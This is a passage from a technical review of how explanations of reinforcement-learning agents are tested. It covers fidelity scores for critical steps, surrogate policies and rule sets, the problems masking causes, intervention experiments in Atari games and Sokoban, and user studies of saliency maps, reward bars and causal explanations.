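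LIME failed only on the comparison of edges, probably because it divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the network's weights are. The patch boundaries therefore appear in every map, so the failure is more a problem with the similarity measure than with LIME.

A method can pass the check without being faithful, because its map could change completely with every new set of weights and still highlight the wrong pixels each time. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to find methods that do not work at all, and use the insertion curve to rank methods.

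### Finding the steps that decide an episode

All the tests so far take one state at a time. Some explanations instead identify the moments in an episode that decided its outcome, as the clips in HIGHLIGHTS are meant to do. A program can test such an explanation by replaying a recorded episode up to the start of the critical stretch, forcing the agent to act at random until the stretch ends, and then letting the agent finish the episode. If the stretch was critical, the return should change a great deal.

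In Pong, for instance, the agent can move at random without harm while the ball is travelling towards its opponent, but if it moves at random just as the ball arrives, it will probably miss.

The test comes from EDGE, a method that fits a statistical model to recorded episodes in order to find the steps that best predict the final reward. EDGE's fidelity score rewards an explanation for finding a short stretch with a large effect:

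$$\text{score} = \log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}.$$

Here $l$ is the length of the stretch, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in the final reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest change possible in the game. Lower scores are better. If random play during 20 of 200 steps changes the final reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log 0.1 - \log 0.5 = -1.61$. If it takes 40 steps to produce the same change, the score is $-0.92$.

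Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, turned the idea of the test into an explanation method. They train a second network, the mask, which decides at every step whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a random one. The mask has to interfere in at least a set share of the steps while keeping the expected return as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_\theta\ \bigl|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\bigr|,$$

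where $\eta$ is the expected return, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the same policy with the mask's interference. A step is important if the mask tends to leave it alone. The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, so it also works for agents without accessible Q-values.

On ten games, from Cart Pole to StarCraft II, the masked agents' returns differed from the original agents' returns by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. The researchers then ran the fidelity test on 500 episodes per agent, with the critical steps making up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each episode. Higher scores are better in their version of the test, so their numbers are not directly comparable with EDGE's. StateMask beat EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in every game and at every setting.

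The size of StateMask's lead depends on the game. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues forced random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest and recorded the fall in the agent's win rate. In Pong, the win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's choice of steps, 63 with EDGE's and 36 with the better of the value-based methods. In the board game Connect 4, it fell by 35 points with StateMask and 33 with EDGE, a gap smaller than StateMask's standard deviation of 3.

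StateMask has an advantage in this test because it is trained to find the steps where random actions do no harm, and the test measures whether random actions do harm at the other steps. This is legitimate, since "critical" has a natural meaning here and StateMask optimises for it directly. But its better result doesn't show whether the chosen steps help anyone understand the agent.

The results also do not show how HIGHLIGHTS would perform. Cheng and colleagues cite it as a source for one of their baselines, but that baseline ranks states by their value $V(s)$, while HIGHLIGHTS ranks them by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. A state in which every action is worth 12 would rank near the top by value but at the bottom by gap. It is therefore unsurprising that random actions in high-value states lowered the win rate in Pong by only 0.4 points.

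A simpler version of the method exposes an assumption about the agent. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, prove that interference can never raise the expected return if random actions are, in every state, no better on average than the agent's own. The mask can then simply maximise the return, with a bonus $\alpha$ for each step at which it interferes:

$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha\, m_t, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the mask interferes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

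The later paper reports fidelity similar to StateMask's with much faster training. However, the assumption can fail for a bad agent, which may do better acting at random in some states. A mask that maximises the return would interfere in those states and mark them as unimportant, although they are where the agent goes wrong. The earlier paper found that StateMask gave more faithful explanations than a return-maximising mask when the agents were poorly trained, and developers are most likely to need explanations for such agents.

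StateMask can also miss important moments. If random play lowers the return by 5 points at one moment and raises it by 5 at another, the mask can randomize the agent's actions at both and leave the return unchanged, so both moments appear unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the approach to teams of agents, also measures the reward lost after random actions at critical steps, but it uses "fidelity" to mean how similarly different agents behave when they share a mask. It also compares the methods by the final reward of the agents trained with them, which measures the training rather than the explanation.

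### Scoring a readable copy

A surrogate policy such as VIPER's decision tree produces actions, so a program can compare it with the agent directly. The usual measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of states in which the two choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\bigr],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the copy. The alternative is to let the copy play and compare its return with the agent's.

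A model that agrees with the agent more often can still collect less return. Qian, Guo and Zhao (*ReShap*, 2026) used a decision tree and logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, to copy a deep Q-network for Lunar Lander. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and the regression in 73.0%, but the tree collected 45.6% of the agent's return and the regression 198.4%.

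Agreement counts every state equally, although a wrong action may be harmless high above the ground but cause a crash just before landing. Small rates of disagreement also add up over an episode. A copy with an independent 1% chance of deviating from the agent at each step has only about a 5% chance of matching it for 300 steps ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable if the goal is to replace the agent with something readable. If the goal is to understand the agent, agreement should be the main measure, because a copy that earns twice the agent's return performs better but describes the agent poorly.

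High agreement can also be uninformative. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, so every copy matched it perfectly. They rightly disregard that result, but such a case could easily go unnoticed in a table of averages.

Neither measure covers whether a person can understand the copy. Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pac-Man match the return of two of the agents almost exactly, but they work on 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. The first split in one of the trees tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for.

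Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to measure readability without human readers. They made about 40,000 copies of trained agents, using linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. They recorded each copy's return and two proxies for reading effort. The time a copy takes to choose an action represents the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole copy.

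The distinction between time and size matters most for trees. A balanced tree with 127 nodes reaches an action after only six questions, but knowing the entire policy requires reading all 127 nodes. A small neural network uses every weight for every decision. The trees were easier to read than the neural networks when measured by time, but a neural network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

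To make the comparison fair, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every copy as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. For example, a linear policy for the game Mountain Car becomes three lines of arithmetic and a search for the largest result. Without this step, copies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of size, because software libraries hide the extra work.

The type of copy with the best trade-off between return and readability varied by environment. It was a neural network for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong. Some fairly readable copies could play Pong from 20 numbers describing the objects on the screen, but none could reach the target score in Seaquest, which uses 180 such numbers. The number of features was the strongest predictor of how long a good copy took to choose an action.

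Kohler and colleagues support their proxy measures by noting that they are consistent with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. They did not test any of the 40,000 copies on people. They also did not report how often each copy chose the same action as the original, so a copy could be short, quick and successful while playing quite differently.

### Scoring logical rules

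The logical rules of Veronese and colleagues call for other measures, because several rules may apply in a state or none at all. Their activation rate for an action $a$ is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps where the agent took } a \text{ and the rules allow } a}{\text{steps where the agent took } a}.$$

Veronese and colleagues ran their test on two agents that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. During training, the overall share of the agents' actions that the rules accounted for rose from about 8% to almost 30%. They take the rise as a sign that the rules increasingly match the agents' behaviour, but even at the end the rules did not account for most actions. The share was highest for picking up or putting down a shelf, which has one clear purpose, and lower for turning, where an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns.

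The formula also fails to penalise rules that allow too much. It penalises only rules that fail to allow what the agent did, so a set of rules permitting every action in every state would have a perfect activation rate but explain nothing. A second measure, of how often the agent did what the rules allowed, would correct this.

Veronese and colleagues' feature coverage is the share of all the conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. Two further measures compare one set of rules with another and have the same form:

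$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

For the syntactic distance, $X$ and $Y$ are the lists of conditions under which the two sets of rules recommend an action. For the semantic distance, they are the actions the two sets allow in the same state. If one set allows left and forward and the other allows only left, the semantic distance is $1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5$. As the warehouse agents trained, the semantic distance between their rules fell for most actions, while the syntactic distance hardly changed. Someone comparing the rules by eye would have missed that the agents were behaving more alike, because their rules still looked different.

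These distances can also show changes that do not appear in the return. In the warehouse and in a second game with opposing agents, the rules kept changing after the return levelled off. But the distances compare descriptions of agents, so if both sets of rules describe their agents badly, a small distance is weak evidence that the agents are alike.

### Inputs the agent never met in training

The most serious objection to the masking tests is that they run the agent on inputs unlike any it saw in training. A Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, has never seen a black screen with a few dozen visible pixels. If it chooses a different action on that screen, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the unfamiliarity of the image. Qian and colleagues warn that crude masking may create such unfamiliar states and lead to unreliable attributions.

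Zero is also a meaningful value. In Lunar Lander, setting all eight features to zero describes a craft that is upright, motionless and exactly at the centre of the pad, with neither leg touching the ground, so the agent responds to that situation rather than to a lack of information. The benchmark scores suggest that the zeros steered the agent towards particular other actions. With TabularSHAP's most important features set to zero, the agent matched its original choice less than 12% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the four actions would match it 25% of the time.

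Huber and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to rescale all their insertion curves to run from 0 to 1. Some of their agents gave a fully covered frame a higher value than the real one, so rescaling turned those agents' curves upside down. It also raised the standard deviation of one set of scores from at most 1.42 to as much as 165.

The Ms. Pac-Man results suggest that masking can favour some explanation methods over others, even though every method faces the same strange inputs. The method using black patches did best when the test used black, and the one using grey patches did best when it used noise, so the test favours methods that alter the inputs in a similar way. Tomsett and colleagues recommend reporting results for several coverings, which reveals the problem but doesn't settle which covering to trust.

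A more thorough solution is to fill the gaps with realistic values. Qian and colleagues do this for their attributions, using the same average over visited states as SVERL, and a masking test could do the same. This is practical with eight features and 200,000 recorded states. With thousands of pixels, hardly any recorded frame will match the visible part exactly, so another network would have to generate the rest, and the score would depend on that network too. Realistic filling also changes what the test measures. If a hidden ghost's position is predictable from the visible ones, the agent may act as before, and the test will count the ghost as unimportant even if the agent was relying on it.

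Adding a little noise, as PGI does, keeps the input closer to the original but tests only small changes. In the spacecraft example, it would miss the height threshold. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also criticises perturbation methods for making each disturbance independently, which means they still miss features that do the same job.

Tests on critical steps avoid much of the difficulty because they change the agent's actions, not its inputs, so the game produces every frame the agent sees. Random actions can still take the agent to unfamiliar positions, such as a corner of the maze it would never have entered, and part of the lost return may come from its poor play there. But these positions could occur in a real game, so the loss is at least evidence about how the agent would cope in them.

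Whether an unfamiliar input makes the test flawed also depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer worried about camera failure may well want to see how the agent responds to a black patch. If the user wants to know why the agent turned right at a junction, it is more natural to change the game itself, for example by moving the ghost, and have the game render the new screen.

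## Experiments that change the game or the network

If an explanation names a cause of an agent's behaviour, changing that cause should change the behaviour, and changing something else should leave it the same. Experimenters can test this by changing the game or the agent's network and watching what the agent does.

In the reward bars for the junction in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, blue ghosts account for the whole 7-point lead of going right over going left. Removing the two ghosts on the right should therefore remove the agent's preference. But those ghosts are also dangerous, so removing them makes the route safer as well as worth fewer points. If the agent still went right, the bars might be wrong, or the added safety might have made up for the lost points. Much of the difficulty in these experiments is changing only the factor given in the explanation.

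### Claims drawn from saliency maps

Researchers who used saliency maps rarely ran such experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. In all 46 of these claims, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

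Two of those three came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorised their games. When they placed an extra pellet beside a path their Pac-Man agent had followed in training, the agent ignored it and repeated its old moves. When they turned a triangular formation in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

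Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 46 claims, including that an agent had learned to aim in Space Invaders. They tested none of these claims individually. The hint-pixel experiment tested their method, but not what they later inferred from its maps.

Atrey and colleagues argue that some of the claims are untestable, such as one that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. That seems too strong, since an experimenter could replace the diver with an enemy and see whether the agent acts the same way. But the experimenter would first have to decide which behaviour counts as misunderstanding. They recommend stating every claim in a form that requires this decision: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

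### Changing pixels and changing the game

A game keeps track of its state, such as the position of every ghost, and draws the screen from it. Like the experiments in this section, saliency methods change something and measure the effect, but they alter the screen after the game has drawn it, often producing an image that no state of the game could produce. For example, a screen with a blurred ghost differs from one where the ghost is far away or missing.

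Atrey and colleagues call a change to the pixels alone a distortion. A semantics-preserving change alters the state of the game but keeps the concept in question. For example, a wall with a gap still has a gap when it is mirrored. A "fat-hand" change, a term they borrow from research on causality, also alters something else that matters, as removing the two ghosts at the junction does. They changed game states directly with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings for every part of the state.

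### Three experiments in Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, which lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps can highlight this tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the pattern of bricks sideways, expecting the highlighted region to move with the tunnel if the explanation was right. The saliency at the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original saliency pattern. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location.

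The second experiment used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have memorised a route and used the score to track its position along it. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps.

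The agent's rewards changed under all four alterations, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. With object saliency, which masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest figure means that one change accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. (The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows the reverse. Only the correlation of 0.041, for the fixed score, is insignificant.)

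This result partly supports the saliency maps. Altering the score harmed the agent's play, which suggests that the agent does depend on the score display, as the maps implied. But the strength of the saliency was much the same whether the agent survived or died, so it did not show how the agent used the score.

The third experiment tested whether the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then changed the enemies' positions. They report no correlation between distance and saliency in either case. However, their figures for perturbation saliency, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, show a correlation in ordinary play. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient.

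| Enemy | Ordinary play | Enemy moved by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

All five correlations in the first column are highly significant, but only the one for enemy 1 remains significant in the second. These results are a better argument for experiments than the paper's text, because someone who only watched the agent play would have had good statistical grounds for the wrong conclusion. The figures for the other four moved enemies are less certain because they come from fewer frames.

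Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but cannot establish them without other evidence.

### How far the conclusion extends

The experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, the actor-critic method A2C. Atrey and colleagues consider the choice of agent arbitrary because they were evaluating explanations, not agents. But a saliency map depends on both the explanation method and the agent, so a different agent could have given different results.

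They also assume that saliency should stay the same as long as the meaning of the scene does. This holds for an agent that has learned a general concept of a tunnel, but an agent that had only learned to exploit tunnels on the right would respond differently to a tunnel on the left, and an accurate saliency map would show the difference. The Breakout experiment is therefore evidence that the agent doesn't treat all tunnels alike, but not that the map misrepresented the agent. Recording where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel moved would have tested the claim more directly.

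Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did measure behaviour. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and calculated the average share of saliency that fell on each type of object over 50 screens. Bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, another actor-critic method. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. At some points in training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of the agents.

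The result suggests that saliency can predict which agents a change will harm. The evidence is weaker than four algorithms would normally provide, because DQN and QR-DQN are closely related and might be fragile for the same reason. The tunnel experiment used A2C, one of the two algorithms whose agents showed little attention to the bricks, so a DQN agent might have reacted differently to the moved tunnel.

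In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on two-ball versions of Pong, then gave them 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents mostly chose the ball with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents that had never earned a reward from the second ball still hit it sometimes, which matched the saliency it continued to receive. These findings fit the advice of Atrey and colleagues, since the researchers drew a hypothesis from the saliency maps and confirmed it by altering the games.

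### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Changing the game shows what an agent responds to, but not what it intends to do several moves later. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, points out that saliency maps also don't account for the agent's plan or goal. Researchers have to examine the network itself to look for a plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their agent had no built-in model of the game to plan with. Each of its network's three layers had a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

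They first tried to read the agent's intentions from those numbers using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers for each possible answer. One set of probes predicted which way the next box to leave a given square would go, or that no box would leave it again. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had computed information about its future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

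Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the agent first seemed to plan to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few internal steps, before the agent had moved far, the predicted route changed to a longer one that kept the puzzle solvable.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the numbers. Each possible answer $k$ has its own list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and they added this list to the network's memory $g$ at the chosen square:

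$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They tested this on 400 puzzles that each had a short and a long route. In 200 the agent walked the route to reach the boxes, and in the other 200 it pushed a box along it. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

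| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so an arbitrary disturbance can sometimes make the agent take the other route. The probe weights did much better in every layer, and the agent still solved the puzzle. This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan the probes decoded, at least in puzzles designed to offer two clear routes.

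### Predictive and causal representations

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar Sokoban network without relying on probes. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels, which mark where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. Erasing the stored values of the path channels at each step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, which still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

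Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the channels according to their labels. For box moves, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using a probe worked 82.5% of the time. The gap was much larger for the agent's own moves, at 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. They conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. For box moves, however, the gap is only 3.8 points, and each figure has an uncertainty of about two points.

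The contrast with Bush and colleagues' results shows how much the design of the test matters. They successfully changed the agent's route with probes in at least 90% of their puzzles, but only the agent's own route mattered in those puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues tested moves from ordinary play, including moves where the agent was pushing a box and its own path channels had no influence.

Their highest scores, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the next action. Changing such channels is an effective way to control an agent but reveals little about its reasons, because they sit close to the output and hold a decision the network has already made. A more informative test used the connections that extend a planned path from one square to the next. The researchers predicted from their account of the mechanism that strengthening these connections would stabilise longer paths.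 When they strengthened them by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

Recent work on language models gives a clearer case of information that a network holds but barely uses. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, contain a readable estimate of how uncertain its next word will be. Varying that estimate across a range of 0.93 units changed the actual uncertainty by at most 0.06. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes could partly predict which animal some models would name in the next sentence. The researchers replaced the relevant activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, and concluded that the models were probably not planning the word.

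Changing an agent's behaviour by editing its network does not prove that the edit found the representation the network normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that different internal changes can produce the same behaviour. The methods in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) edit an agent's activations to make it prefer one of two routes in a grid world, although its training favoured neither. Success would show that the edit can control the agent, but not that the agent already had a concept of the route.

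Adding a list of numbers to a network's memory, like showing it a half-black screen, can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. To avoid this, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes moving only among activations that resemble the network's natural ones.

### Playing Connect Four with hidden colours

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train the agent on incomplete ones. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four. During training, they hid the colours of up to half the pieces on the board, chosen at random. The positions of all pieces stayed visible so that the agent could still make legal moves.

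They then used this agent to compare attribution methods. Before each move, a method scored the pieces by their importance to the move the agent would make if it could see every colour. The agent then saw the colours of only the highest-scoring half and chose its move. Each method played 1,000 games against every other method.

DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, which both pass scores backwards through the network, tied for best with a method that searches directly for a small set of pieces that preserves the agent's decision. Plain gradients and two other backward methods, LRP and DeepTaylor, did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last.

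The researchers also checked the methods against a known answer, using 500 final positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The three pieces that the move completed were very likely the reason the agent chose it. Shapley values calculated by sampling identified at least two of the three in at least 75% of the positions. DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation, plain gradients and LRP did much better, although gradients and LRP had been mediocre in the tournament.

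The Shapley values were less accurate when the calculation included boards with more than half the colours hidden, because the agent's choices on such boards were often close to random. This happened even with an agent that had trained on boards with any share of the colours hidden. The researchers suspect that its training gave it too little incentive to choose sensibly when almost all the colours were hidden. So even if an agent has trained on incomplete inputs, its responses to them may not be meaningful.

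A method can also win games without explaining the agent's moves well. The method that searched for a small set of pieces did well in the tournament but less well at finding the winning line, because the pieces it chose often led the agent to the right move for a different reason. The results also apply to an agent trained specially for the test. It beat a search program in 66% of games, while an agent trained with all the colours visible won 93.6%, so the two agents may choose their moves for different reasons.

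### What interventions add and what they cost

Interventions can show whether an agent relies on what an explanation names, which a user study can't establish. A participant who wrongly believed that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies might still predict its route well, as long as the memorised route happened to avoid them. Masking scores also measure an effect on the agent, but moving an enemy within the game measures an effect in a situation that could occur.

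This kind of evidence is hard to gather. Atrey and colleagues needed versions of the games with adjustable states, and they note that editing screens by hand would be more tedious. They also expect repeated changes to work badly on agents with a memory, because these agents may carry the effects of one change into the next. Bush and colleagues needed access to the network's memory, thousands of recorded games to train the probes, and 50 handmade puzzles, which they rotated and reflected to make 400. An engineer working with a physical robot may have none of these, and some changes would be unsafe to try.

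Automation has made these experiments less laborious, but they are still difficult. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned, without showing them the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote. On average, the research agents recovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 findings. They were better at reading information from the network than at using it to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and they missed the finding that the Sokoban agent plans from the boxes and the targets at the same time. When Du and Chung removed two features that encouraged persistence, the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the drop was especially large for interventions.

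Most of these experiments also test one claim about one agent and don't rank explanation methods. The Connect Four tournament is an exception, but it compares only attribution methods. To compare reward bars with a decision tree in this way, researchers would have to derive a prediction from each about the same change to the same game. The tree gives a definite prediction for any state its features can describe, but the bars describe only the present state, so someone has to decide what they imply about a different one.

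## User studies that test prediction and choice between agents

User studies measure how well people can work out an agent's next move from an explanation, such as a set of reward bars. Researchers divide participants into groups, give each group a different explanation of the same agent, and ask everyone the same questions. Participants may have to predict what the agent will do, tell its behaviour apart from that of other agents, or judge which rewards it values most.

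The studies score people on different scales, so it helps to express the gap between two groups in units of the usual spread within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two groups' average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation within a group. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Few of the papers report $d$ for their main result, but the statistics they do report are sometimes enough to calculate it.

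### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson and colleagues ran one of the few studies with a true no-explanation baseline. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment at greater length. The researchers brought 124 people at Oregon State University into a laboratory for two hours. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, but 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

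The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. A tank sits in the middle of four quadrants and has to attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack, and gave their reasons. They then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. Because the explanations came after each prediction, participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions.

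At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions against four ideas, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither ($p = 0.005$). If the two groups were about equal in size, the published statistics imply a gap of about 23 percentage points, or $d = 0.74$.

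Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both saliency maps and reward bars to do significantly better than the baseline. This does not show that both explanations contributed, because the papers report no test comparing the group that saw both with the group that saw only the bars. Their comparison of everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not gives reasonable evidence that bars helped ($p = 0.012$, $d$ about 0.46). The same comparison for maps gives weak evidence ($p = 0.086$, $d$ about 0.31).

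The descriptions also suggest that people learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people noticed that the agent predicted losses from friendly fire that never occurred, a flaw left over from its training, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars had made no difference, this would happen about once in 256 times. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but only 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps. If the maps had made no difference, at least 10 of the 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time.

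The prediction results were less favourable. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both considered the tank's own health, then who was friend or foe, then the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. They may be right, but they picked out these decisions after seeing the results. If the four groups had been ranked at random at each decision, the same pattern would have appeared at three or more decisions about 10% of the time.

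At two other decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars got one of them wrong. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for an explanation to help. Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations cancels out the explanations' effects. But someone who has to choose an explanation before knowing which situations will arise needs that average.

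Overload more convincingly explains the effort the task took. People who saw reward bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (an effect of 0.54 standard deviations). The group that saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions in words. The method uses a graph of the game's variables, with arrows showing which variables affect which others and through which actions. A person draws the graph, and the system estimates the size of each effect from the agent's training. To explain why the agent did not build barracks, for example, the system compares the chain of effects from building barracks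 with the chain from the action the agent chose. It then reports that the agent has one supply depot where three would be best, and that more depots would help it destroy enemy units and buildings.

The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them equally among four groups. The first group watched clips of the agent playing StarCraft II with no explanation. The second also learned which variable each action was likely to increase. The third received causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version of them. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong answer earned none.

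| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given ordinary causal explanations scored an average of 2.4 points higher than those given no explanation ($p = 0.006$), a $d$ of about 0.87 when estimated from the published confidence interval. They also scored higher than those given relevant-variable explanations ($p = 0.034$). The averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know", so the scores correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 with none. The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group.

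This is the clearest evidence from these studies that an explanation can improve predictions, and it depends on having a group without explanations. Relevant-variable explanations were only 0.4 points better than no explanation ($p = 0.93$). Without that group, readers might have concluded that both methods improve predictions and that one improves them more.

Some of the participants' improvement may have come from learning about StarCraft rather than about the agent. They rated their own StarCraft experience at 2.0 out of 5 on average, and the graph contains facts about the game that a person supplied, such as what barracks are for. A group that received a short lesson on StarCraft, but no information about the agent, would have helped to separate the two. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between experience and scores, which is somewhat at odds with this interpretation, although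 they note that their scenario differed from the standard game.

### Clips of the agent at play

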